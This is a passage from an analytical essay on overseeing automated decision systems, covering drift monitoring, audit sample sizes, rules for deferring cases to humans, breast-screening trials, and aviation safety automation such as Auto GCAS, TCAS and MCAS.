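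A system that passes the test may still perform worse later because of *drift*, a change in how well a system performs as the world around it changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists possible causes, including new equipment, a different mix of patients, revised medical codes and changes in how common a disease is. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, the system may read its images less well even though nobody has changed the model.

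Overseers can detect some drift within days by monitoring the inputs. If the average age of patients jumps or a usually complete field is suddenly blank, something has changed, though it may not have affected accuracy. To check accuracy, they must compare outputs with correct answers, which may take months to arrive. They should also break down the results by hospital, device and patient group, because *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it deteriorates in one of these subgroups. Suppose fifty clinics of equal size each have an error rate of 2%. If a faulty camera raises one clinic's rate to 30%, the overall rate rises only to about 2.6%.

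A stopping rule sets out in advance what result will lead the organisation to restrict or suspend the system. Without one, managers facing a backlog have a strong incentive to explain away a bad month. Suspension also requires a fallback, such as an earlier version of the software or enough trained staff to do the work. An organisation that has dismissed those staff may be unable to withdraw its system even if it has the authority to do so.

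### Who watches and who acts

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) arranges these duties in three layers. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines oversight as deliberate work to reduce risk, and counts it as effective only if harm becomes less likely or less severe.

Oversight of a system that looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, can have three layers. In the *real-time layer*, a radiologist watches individual outputs and corrects a wrong report before it affects the patient. People in the *systemic layer* study results across many patients and can retrain the system, change how staff use it or limit it to certain groups. The *compliance layer* enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might, for example, use patients' reports to insist on retraining.

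The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake can fix each report but not the model, so she needs a way to tell someone who can fix the model about the pattern. In each layer, overseers need relevant information, the ability to notice and interpret it, and the authority and practical means to intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people shared the oversight role in a way that might have let each leave the work to the other. The template is therefore useful for planning, but they did not measure whether using it prevented harm.

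The framework still includes case-level review, so it does not prove that an organisation can do without it. An organisation that removes the real-time layer loses its only means of stopping an individual mistake before it takes effect. The systemic layer can limit how many more mistakes follow, but only if the people running it learn of the first one.

### How much an audit can reveal

One way to find out is a random audit, in which people check a sample of completed cases. Suppose auditors check *n* cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

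(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean cases, the auditors can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they must check 30,000 cases without finding an error, which takes 5,000 hours at ten minutes a case. The system must also be considerably better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would contain three errors on average and would be clean only about 5% of the time. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the sample would be clean about 74% of the time.

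Small groups are even harder to audit. A random sample of 300 will include only about six cases from a clinic that handles 2% of the patients. The approximation is too rough for so few cases, but by the exact formula, six cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. Auditors who are worried about that clinic need to sample it separately.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error, but they may have the same weakness that the system was adopted to compensate for. If they notice only half of the errors, the upper limit doubles to about 6/*n*. Unlike a reviewer with a queue, auditors can spend an hour on a case, have two people judge it separately, and hide the system's answer until both have finished. But adding more experts will not reveal an error that all of them would miss.

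Records of what happened later can help with both problems. A hospital can search all its cases for patients who returned with the disease that the system ruled out, instead of hoping that a sample includes a few, and a patient's later illness doesn't depend on an auditor's opinion. These records have gaps, since people move away or die of something else, and the result may arrive too late to protect those treated in the meantime. The system's decisions can also hide its errors if only the patients it flags see a specialist, just as judges' decisions hide theirs in bail records.

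### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the photographs of the retina. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends repeating the test in a year.

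*Multimodal Retinal Imaging for Systemic Microvascular Phenotyping* lists conditions for deploying AI on retinal photographs, including a defined group of patients, compatible cameras, a threshold for action and a procedure for failures. IDx-DR had such limits, as it was for use with a specified camera in adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. In the trial of 900 patients that supported its authorisation, it detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, exceeding thresholds the researchers had set in advance. They measured it against an expert reading centre, so the trial showed that it met a standard but not that it was better than the doctors who might otherwise have screened these patients.

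Suppose a service screens 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the disease. If the system detects 87% of the people who are ill and clears 91% of those who are healthy, it finds 870 cases, misses 130 and correctly clears 8,190 people. About 1.6% of the people it clears are therefore ill. The service could send a random sample of cleared patients to a specialist. A sample of 300 would contain about five missed cases on average. If the system deteriorated and missed twice as many, the sample would contain about nine, which could easily happen by chance even without any deterioration. In a sample of 3,000, the expected numbers are about 47 and 92, far enough apart that a rule to stop the system at 70 missed cases would work well.

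Repeating the test each year gives most missed patients another chance to be detected, since the disease usually develops slowly. If two yearly tests were independent, the system would miss 1.7% of ill patients both times (13% of 13%). But it may miss the same eye again for the same reason, and some patients will not return. The case for autonomous screening is therefore stronger where the service can follow patients up.

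*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), a paper on unclear responsibility for clinical AI, includes diabetic eye screening in Thailand among its cases. When Google researchers studied their own screening system in Thai clinics, it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months, often because the rooms were too bright for a good photograph. Some patients were then told to travel to a specialist even though they might have had nothing wrong. Solving this required someone to notice how many images failed and do something about the rooms, which a doctor checking each completed result would not have done.

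### Insulin doses within a doctor's limits

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, without a doctor approving each dose. According to Gupta, clinicians set its targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor sets a target for morning blood sugar of 80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. If readings stay above the target, the system may add 2 units of insulin, up to 40 units a day. If a reading falls below 70, it must stop giving doses and tell the patient to call. For a frail patient who lives alone and dreads collapsing from low blood sugar, the doctor could choose a higher target. She would still weigh the risks with that patient, as Parsons and Rodman want, but would do it once instead of at every dose.

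Limits of this kind contain errors but do not prevent them. Suppose the patient's meter reads 40 too high, so a healthy 100 appears as 140. Starting from 20 units, the system could add 2 units ten times before it reached the maximum, and every increase would be correct given the reading. A doctor who reviewed one of those doses would probably approve it. A laboratory blood test or a record of the patient's dizzy spells would be more likely to reveal the fault. Severe low blood sugar is dangerous, and rare enough that a random sample of doses would miss most episodes, so the supplier should investigate every one that is reported.

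### The event filter at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, has always had to automate its selection of data because people could never review every case. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside its largest detectors, producing more data than any computer could store. A filter called the *trigger* therefore selects what to keep. Fast electronics pick out about 100,000 crossings a second, and software reduces these to a few thousand. The experiment permanently loses the rest, well over 99.9% of the total.

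Physicists control the filter by writing a list of what it should keep, such as particles above a certain energy. At CMS, one of the two largest experiments, part of the filter is now a neural network that selects collisions that differ from ordinary ones. To check what the filter throws away, the physicists also keep some crossings at random and a fixed fraction of those that pass looser rules. If such a sample contains 1,000 events of a type the filter should keep, and the filter would have kept 950 of them, its efficiency for that type is 95%.

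The audit arithmetic applies here too. If a million random crossings contain no example of some unknown event, that shows only that the event occurs in fewer than about 3 crossings per million. At 40 million crossings a second, that could still be 120 events every second. Physicists therefore also simulate rare events to estimate how many the filter would lose, but this works only for events that somebody has thought of.

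The collider is an unusually simple case, since nobody is owed an explanation for a discarded collision and nobody suffers if the filter is wrong. But other organisations could copy the practice of sampling what the system rejects. A bank could lend to a few applicants whom its system would refuse, and see how many repay.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

A hospital can promise audits and stopping rules as easily as it can promise a reviewer. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent".

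That conclusion goes further than the finding he describes. A study may leave out a procedure that exists, especially if it is mainly about how the system was built, and engineers may have monitored a system that clinicians did not. Twelve studies also cannot show what most hospitals do. But if researchers described a deployment without mentioning clinicians' later role, that role probably wasn't prominent.

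Hospitals that want to monitor their AI systems better have little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave little detail on which measures or statistical methods to use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* still lists open questions about which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a system when correct answers are late or scarce.

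Defenders of system-level oversight can reply that case-level review also often exists only on paper, and that fake oversight is easier to expose at the system level. An inspector cannot see whether a reviewer thought about a past case, but she can ask when the last audit took place, how many cases it covered, what it found and who acted on the result. She can also ask the hospital to suspend the system for an hour, to check whether staff know how to do it.

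Continuing oversight is also possible in practice. One national virtual care service used AI to help decide how urgently patients needed care. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer at Healthdirect Australia, told the digital health news service Pulse+IT that the feedback loop for clinicians' overrides was among the virtual care service's most valuable forms of governance. Her account comes from someone who led the service, and it does not show how much harm the loop prevented. The loop also depended on clinicians who still saw individual cases. A fully autonomous system produces no overrides, so its operator has to pay for audits and follow-up to replace them.

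The reply therefore succeeds only if somebody outside the project can demand the evidence and stop the system if that evidence is missing. Green would require an agency to plan its monitoring before getting approval. A regulator could go further and let the approval expire unless the organisation produces recent audits and outcome records. A hospital that neglected them would then lose the use of its system even if no patient had yet been harmed.

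## The case for dividing cases between people and the system

A hospital can let the system handle the cases on which it makes fewer mistakes than a doctor and give the rest to a doctor, rather than having every output checked or none. People who favour this think that average accuracy is a poor guide to who should do a task, because whichever is worse on average may still be better on many individual cases.

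*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats the division as an optimisation problem. An organisation has a set of cases and a fixed amount of human effort, such as the number of readings its doctors can do. To minimise total error, it must choose which cases to leave entirely to the algorithm and how much effort to devote to each of the rest. Automating every case or none of them is rarely the best solution.

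Raghu and colleagues tested dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the retina graded for diabetic eye disease. The doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from the roughly 5% of photographs on which the doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm. The rest came from using the time saved by automation to have more doctors read the remaining photographs. If a clinic has time for 1,000 readings of 1,000 photographs and automates 600 of them, two or three doctors can read each of the other 400.

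The study used stored photographs and reported results for many different shares of automation, so the best results may slightly overstate how well the method works. It also found that the algorithm could select a group containing 44% of the photographs and make no mistakes on it. The true error rate could still be about 0.4% (by the audit arithmetic, for 700 photographs without a mistake), but the finding suggests that even a hospital that considers a machine's mistakes much worse than a doctor's could automate some of the work.

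### The referral rule

To divide cases well, an organisation needs a rule for each one. It should refer a case to a person when the expected cost of the system's error is greater than the expected cost of the person's error plus the cost of review:

*p*ₛ × *L* > *p*ₕ × *L* + *c*

Here *p*ₛ is the probability that the system would get this case wrong, and *p*ₕ is the probability that the person would. *L* is the harm a wrong answer does, in money or any other unit. If missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm, each kind of mistake needs its own probability and *L*. The burden of review, *c*, includes the person's time and any harm from the delay.

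Suppose a mistake in eye screening costs $2,000 on average and a doctor's review costs $20. On a dark, blurred photograph, the system has a 15% chance of error, while a doctor who can also look at the patient's records has a 6% chance. The expected cost is $300 if the system decides and $140 if the doctor does ($120 for possible mistakes and $20 for the review), so the system should refer the case. On a clearer photograph, the system has a 2% chance of error and the doctor 1.5%. The expected cost is then $40 for the system and $50 for the doctor, so the system should keep the case even though the doctor is slightly more accurate.

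The rule accounts for the doctor's private information through *p*ₕ. The system doesn't need access to the patient's records, but it has to predict which photographs the records will help the doctor interpret, which is difficult without access.

### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

The simplest way to apply the rule is to consider only the system's confidence. The system estimates the probability of disease in each case, and the designer sets two thresholds, say 0.1 and 0.9. The system reports "healthy" below 0.1 and "disease" above 0.9, and sends everything in between to a doctor.

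A fixed confidence threshold works if the doctor is equally good at every case. Dividing the referral rule by *L* gives *p*ₛ > *p*ₕ + *c*/*L*. If *p*ₕ is always 5% and *c*/*L* is always 1%, the system should refer whenever its own chance of error is above 6%, which is what a threshold does. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves the more general result that referring cases by confidence alone is the special case of deferral in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

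Doctors' accuracy varies. Madras and colleagues imagine a system for detecting melanoma that is bad at recognising melanoma without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those patients to a doctor. But if the system is wrong about 20% of them and the doctor about 30%, the patients are better off with the system, even though it is unsure. With a threshold, the system also keeps cases it should refer, when it is fairly confident but the doctor knows the condition very well.

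*Learning to defer* takes the person's errors into account. The designer collects past cases for which three things are known: the facts the system can see, the correct answer, and the answer the person gave. The model then learns to choose among the possible answers and one extra option, "defer". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train it by minimising this loss on each past case:

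loss = −log *q*(correct answer) − *r* × log *q*(defer)

The model gives each option a weight *q*, and the weights add up to 1. The value of *r* is 1 if the person was right about the case and 0 if not. The first term rewards the model for putting weight on the correct answer. The second rewards it for putting weight on "defer", but only in cases the person got right.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible model gives each answer a weight proportional to its probability, and gives "defer" a weight proportional to the probability that the person is right. The model then chooses the option with the largest weight. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of disease and the doctor has an 80% chance of being right. The weights are proportional to 0.7 for disease, 0.3 for healthy and 0.8 for deferring, so the model defers. If the doctor had only a 60% chance of being right, the model would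 answer "disease". This is the referral rule when review costs nothing and all mistakes are equally bad, and the designer can add a review cost.

A designer could instead train one model to do the task and another to predict the person's errors, and compare the two, as Raghu and colleagues did. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, that works just as well. With less data, it works less well because the first model is trained partly on cases that the person will end up handling. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of picture perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, the combined method got 70% right and the separate models 62%. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later extensions of the method that choose among several experts.

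Most of the experts in these experiments were simulated, which makes the results less convincing than they look. A simulated expert doesn't get tired or change its answer after seeing the system's output.

Dividing cases can also make decisions less fair. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a moderator who worked with a model to find offensive tweets, and measured how much more often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model and 3 for the moderator. Dividing the tweets between them by comparing separate confidence scores produced a gap of 45 points for the whole system. An auditor who tested the model and the moderator separately would have missed the larger gap.

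### How people respond to the division

A referral rule can change the behaviour it depends on. Estimates of *p*ₕ usually come from records of how well people judged cases before the system took over some of them or showed people its output. Afterwards, people may interpret cases differently or put in less effort, in which case the old records no longer show how well they perform.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, allow for this without modelling how people think. They measure *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability *x* of being true. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the case when that number is greater than *V*(*x*) and otherwise have a person decide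 it.

To estimate *V*, they asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 factual statements each, with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they contributed something. But when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They were too sure of themselves, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. In an earlier experiment, professional radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it put the probability at 50%.

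The best design was therefore to automate the statements on which the AI was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's estimate. In a second experiment with new participants, this design was right 74.9% of the time. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, and people who decided every statement with the AI's help were right 72.3% of the time. Hiding the AI's estimate on the referred statements made almost no difference (74.7%), so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI.

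Allowing for people's responses also made the forecasts more accurate. In one design, people saw only a low, middle or high rating from the AI. The forecast based on how people did without help was that they would judge 61% of the statements with a low rating correctly. The forecast from *V* was 73%, which matched the result.

Because *V* describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could also estimate the effect of using a better system. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model with access to the web. The best design would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but it would beat full automation by only 0.4 percentage points. People would prevent one error for about every 35 reviews, so review would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost at least 35 times as much as a review. The estimate assumes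 that people would respond to the new AI's probabilities as they did to the old one's, which nobody has tested. But it suggests that even where dividing cases makes sense today, the benefit may soon be too small to justify the reviews.

Other tasks may call for showing people less. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, treat what the person sees as part of the design, and cite an experiment in which people did better when they knew that the AI had deferred a case but did not see its prediction. The effect of a recommendation also depends on what the person already thinks. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. A recommendation had little effect on people who already strongly agreed with it and a large effect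 on those who strongly disagreed. So what a hospital shows its doctors will matter most when the system's recommendation contradicts a doctor's firm opinion.

### Breast screening

The largest tests of dividing cases come from breast screening, where two radiologists usually read every mammogram in much of Europe. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) simulated a division using stored mammograms from Germany. The AI decided the cases it was confident about and referred the others to a radiologist. On its own, the AI was worse than the average radiologist at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women. Yet the division found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1 point more of the healthy women, with the AI handling 63% of the mammograms. A system can therefore be worse than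 a person overall and still be worth using for part of the work. But the simulation used radiologists' recorded readings of an ordinary mix of mammograms, and they might have read differently if the AI had sent them only the difficult ones.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more cautious division on real patients. It randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

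The AI therefore determined how much human effort each mammogram would get, which is the problem Raghu and colleagues had described, but it never decided a case alone. The radiologists could also see its score and the areas it had marked as suspicious, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from dividing the work and how much from ordinary decision support.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports early results in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers (338 against 262). According to Nordic Life Science's *AI*, the extra cancers were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and false positives did not increase.

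The final results concern *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next scheduled one. These are a good test because they include cancers that the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, set out to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, though many reports called it a 12% reduction. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* more accurately describes the numbers as comparable, despite its headline. The trial shows that radiologists could do far fewer readings without missing noticeably more cancers.

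The trial also measured sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, which Epocrates reports as 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret because the AI group had more cancers in total, even though random assignment should have made the groups about equally ill. Counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, there were 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the difference may be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have come to light later, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating those would only have harmed her. Later screening rounds should help to show how many there were of each kind.

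### When the system's confidence is wrong

The referral rule fails if its probabilities are wrong. Raghu and colleagues found that their neural network ranked photographs well but that its scores were poor estimates of its chance of error, a common fault. If the system estimates a 2% chance of error on cases where the true chance is 12%, it will keep patients whom a doctor should see.

The usual remedy is *calibration*, in which the designer groups past cases by score and replaces each score with the share of that group that turned out to have the disease. Agarwal and colleagues did this for their statements with 200 groups. But a score can be right on average and still wrong for a rare kind of patient. Suppose the system gives 1,000 patients a 2% chance of error. For 900 of them the true chance is 1%, and for 100 with an unusual condition it is 11%. The system makes about 20 mistakes, as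 predicted, but keeps 100 patients it should have referred. A hospital can calibrate separately for conditions it knows about, but for the others it has to rely on audits of unreviewed cases.

### When the cases change

Drift can make the estimate of the system's errors outdated, and staff changes can do the same to the estimate of the doctors' errors. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the designer can recalibrate if the change is slow. Recalibrating requires recent cases that both the system and a person have judged, but dividing the cases makes these scarce because nobody reviews the ones the system keeps. The hospital therefore has to get them from random audits.

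Sudden changes are more dangerous, since a system can be very confident about a kind of case that wasn't in its training data. A separate check can send doctors any case that looks unlike that data, however confident the system is. After an obvious change, such as a new scanner, doctors can read every case until the hospital has recalibrated the system. Researchers are also working on methods that adapt as the data change, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites some of them.

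### When reviewers see only hard cases

The cases that confuse a system often confuse people too. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people without the AI's help were somewhat more accurate on the statements it was confident about than on the others. People's accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases is therefore likely to overestimate their accuracy on the cases a system refers to them.

Suppose doctors are wrong about 2% of the easy photographs, which make up four fifths of the total, and 17% of the hard ones, so their overall error rate is 5%. The system is wrong about 12% of the hard ones. A designer who compares that 12% with the doctors' overall 5% will refer every hard photograph to the doctors and make the results worse, because the doctors are wrong about 17% of them. The designer needs to measure the doctors' error rate on referred cases, while they work under the new arrangement.

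The work also becomes harder. If an easy photograph takes one minute and a hard one four, automating the easy 80% of the photographs saves only half of the doctors' time. A hospital that cut its staff by 80% would leave the others with two and a half times as much work as they could do. (MASAI's 44% counts readings, not hours.)

Reviewers may also lose their sense of what is normal. In the fact-checking experiment, 65% of all statements were true, but only 57% of the statements people received when the AI's estimate was hidden were true. Agarwal and colleagues told people the new figure, and a hospital could tell its doctors the equivalent figure for their cases. It could also mix some easy cases with known answers into their queue, which would keep them in practice and show whether their accuracy was slipping. The extra readings cost money, so the hospital should include that cost in *c*.

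### When there are too few reviewers

A fixed threshold does not adjust to the number of people available. Suppose a service receives 1,000 cases a day, its doctors can read 100, and the rule normally refers 90. If a faulty camera lowers the system's confidence and it starts to refer 250, the queue grows by 150 a day. Before long the doctors will rush, and their error rate will rise while more cases depend on them.

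Raghu and colleagues rank cases by how much a person would reduce the expected error, and refer cases from the top of the list until the budget runs out. This has the same effect as raising *c* until only 100 cases qualify. Gao and colleagues' method can adjust to a new review cost without retraining the model. The hospital can also use the ranking to work out what the shortage costs. If reviewing the first case that misses out would cost $20 and reduce the expected harm by $90, the hospital loses $70 by not having another doctor available.

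Ranking makes the best use of too few doctors, but it means that a patient who would see a doctor on a quiet day might not see one on a busy day. This is hard to justify to the patient, and it may be illegal if the patient has a right to human intervention, since that right does not depend on the length of the queue. In those cases, the hospital has to make the patient wait or find more staff.

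## The case for letting the system check the person

A hospital with too few doctors to review the system's decisions could have the system check the doctors' decisions instead. The doctors would decide every case, and the system would respond when it detected a likely mistake. Software can check a decision in seconds, so patients would not have to wait. The system could help even if it were no better than the doctors at deciding cases, as long as the benefit of catching their mistakes outweighed the trouble it caused when it was wrong.

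### Warning, correction and takeover

A system that checks people can have three powers. Suppose a nurse sets a drug pump to ten times the usual dose. With a *warning*, the pump displays the usual dose and she decides whether to go ahead. With a *correction*, the pump overrides her by replacing her setting with the usual dose. In a *takeover*, the pump controls the dose until the danger has passed, then returns control to her.

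A false warning distracts a nurse only briefly if she recognises it as false, but a false correction harms the patient unless somebody notices and reverses it. A system therefore needs to be more accurate to make corrections than to give warnings. But a warning is useless to someone who cannot respond in time. A system that can take over works even if the person is unconscious, though it makes it harder to say who is to blame when things go wrong.

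Aviation has decades of experience in giving machines this kind of power. The systems described here follow rules that engineers programmed, rather than learning from data. They are therefore precedents for dividing authority between people and machines, but they provide no evidence about the accuracy of machine learning.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in his F-16 during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. He was less than four seconds from death when the jet automatically rolled upright and climbed.

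The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over. It predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it prompts the pilot to act. If he does nothing, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a steep climb and then gives back control.

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority:

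1. Do no harm: it must not make the aircraft go out of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere: it must let the pilot fly low, fight and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

The second requirement explains why the system acts so late. Fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose. Suppose they normally pull up with at least two seconds to spare, and the automatic recovery needs one and a half seconds. A system that stepped in five seconds before impact would interrupt many safe dives, and pilots would soon switch it off. If it waits until the last second and a half, almost every pilot who was going to pull up has already done so. Acting late makes false alarms rare, but it leaves almost no margin if anything disturbs the recovery.

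The pilot can also disturb an automatic recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team at first let pilots override the recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on having the final say. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, recalled that overriding it for 0.3 seconds could mean losing hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore stopped pilots from rolling the aircraft or turning its nose sideways during a recovery. Pilots could still pull up harder, and they could switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. With these limits, a disoriented pilot was unlikely to defeat the recovery by accident, but one who knew the recovery was a mistake could stop it immediately.

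The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved by the system since September 2014. In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 560, but most of the pilots it rescues would otherwise have died.

### The collision at Überlingen

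The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) falls between systems that warn and systems that correct. It tells pilots to climb or descend but leaves them to fly the aircraft. Each unit exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it gives an alert 48 seconds before that moment and an instruction at 35 seconds. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The designers expected pilots to respond within five seconds, without asking an air traffic controller.

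On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane carrying two were approaching the same point above Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs what happened. A controller in Zurich was working alone and moving between two screens ten feet apart to deal with a late arrival. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone line. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to phone him but could not get through.

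The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system said "climb", but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told the crew to look for traffic on their right, when it was coming from their left. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died in the collision.

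By then the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet. The planes would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Boeing's crew had also ignored it, stayed level and passed above the Tupolev. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS, so letting each crew choose was more dangerous than requiring both to obey the same one.

Both crews had followed their training. The Tupolev's manual listed the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual followed American guidance, which was to obey TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, strengthened its rules from November 2003. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, summarises them. A TCAS instruction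 now takes precedence over a controller's, and pilots must follow it unless doing so would clearly endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if they think they can see the other aircraft. Near Yaizu in Japan, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, the pilot of a Boeing 747 saw a DC-10 approaching and decided that the controller's instruction to descend was safer than the TCAS instruction to climb. The two aircraft, with 677 people on board, missed each other by about 130 feet. The pilot seemed to have information that TCAS lacked, but the investigators said it was practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movement by eye at that speed and height.

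Giving TCAS priority dealt with only one cause of the Überlingen collision. A last-second check in the cockpit does not make up for poor system-level oversight on the ground. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, argued that the German investigators had paid too little attention to how managers should assess the risks of maintenance that takes controllers' equipment out of service. The Swiss air traffic organisations had also missed chances to learn from two similar near misses.

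### When the system is wrong

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is the strongest warning against giving such systems more power. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

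The pilots could use two switches to disable the motor that moved the tail surface. Another Lion Air crew had done so the day before the first crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew that crashed did not know what was moving the tail. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but they were flying too fast to move the tail surface by hand, and they turned the motor back on. Boeing later made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act.

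| | Auto GCAS | TCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Aircraft's position and a terrain map | Signals from the other aircraft, separate from the controller's radar | One sensor, without comparing it with the second |
| Task | Avoid the ground | Avoid another aircraft | Lower the nose when it seems too high |
| Time for a person to decide | A few seconds at most | About 35 seconds | Several minutes on the flights that crashed |
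| Way to stop it | Paddle on the control stick | Pilots fly the aircraft and may refuse if obeying would clearly endanger it | Switches, if the pilots realised they needed them |

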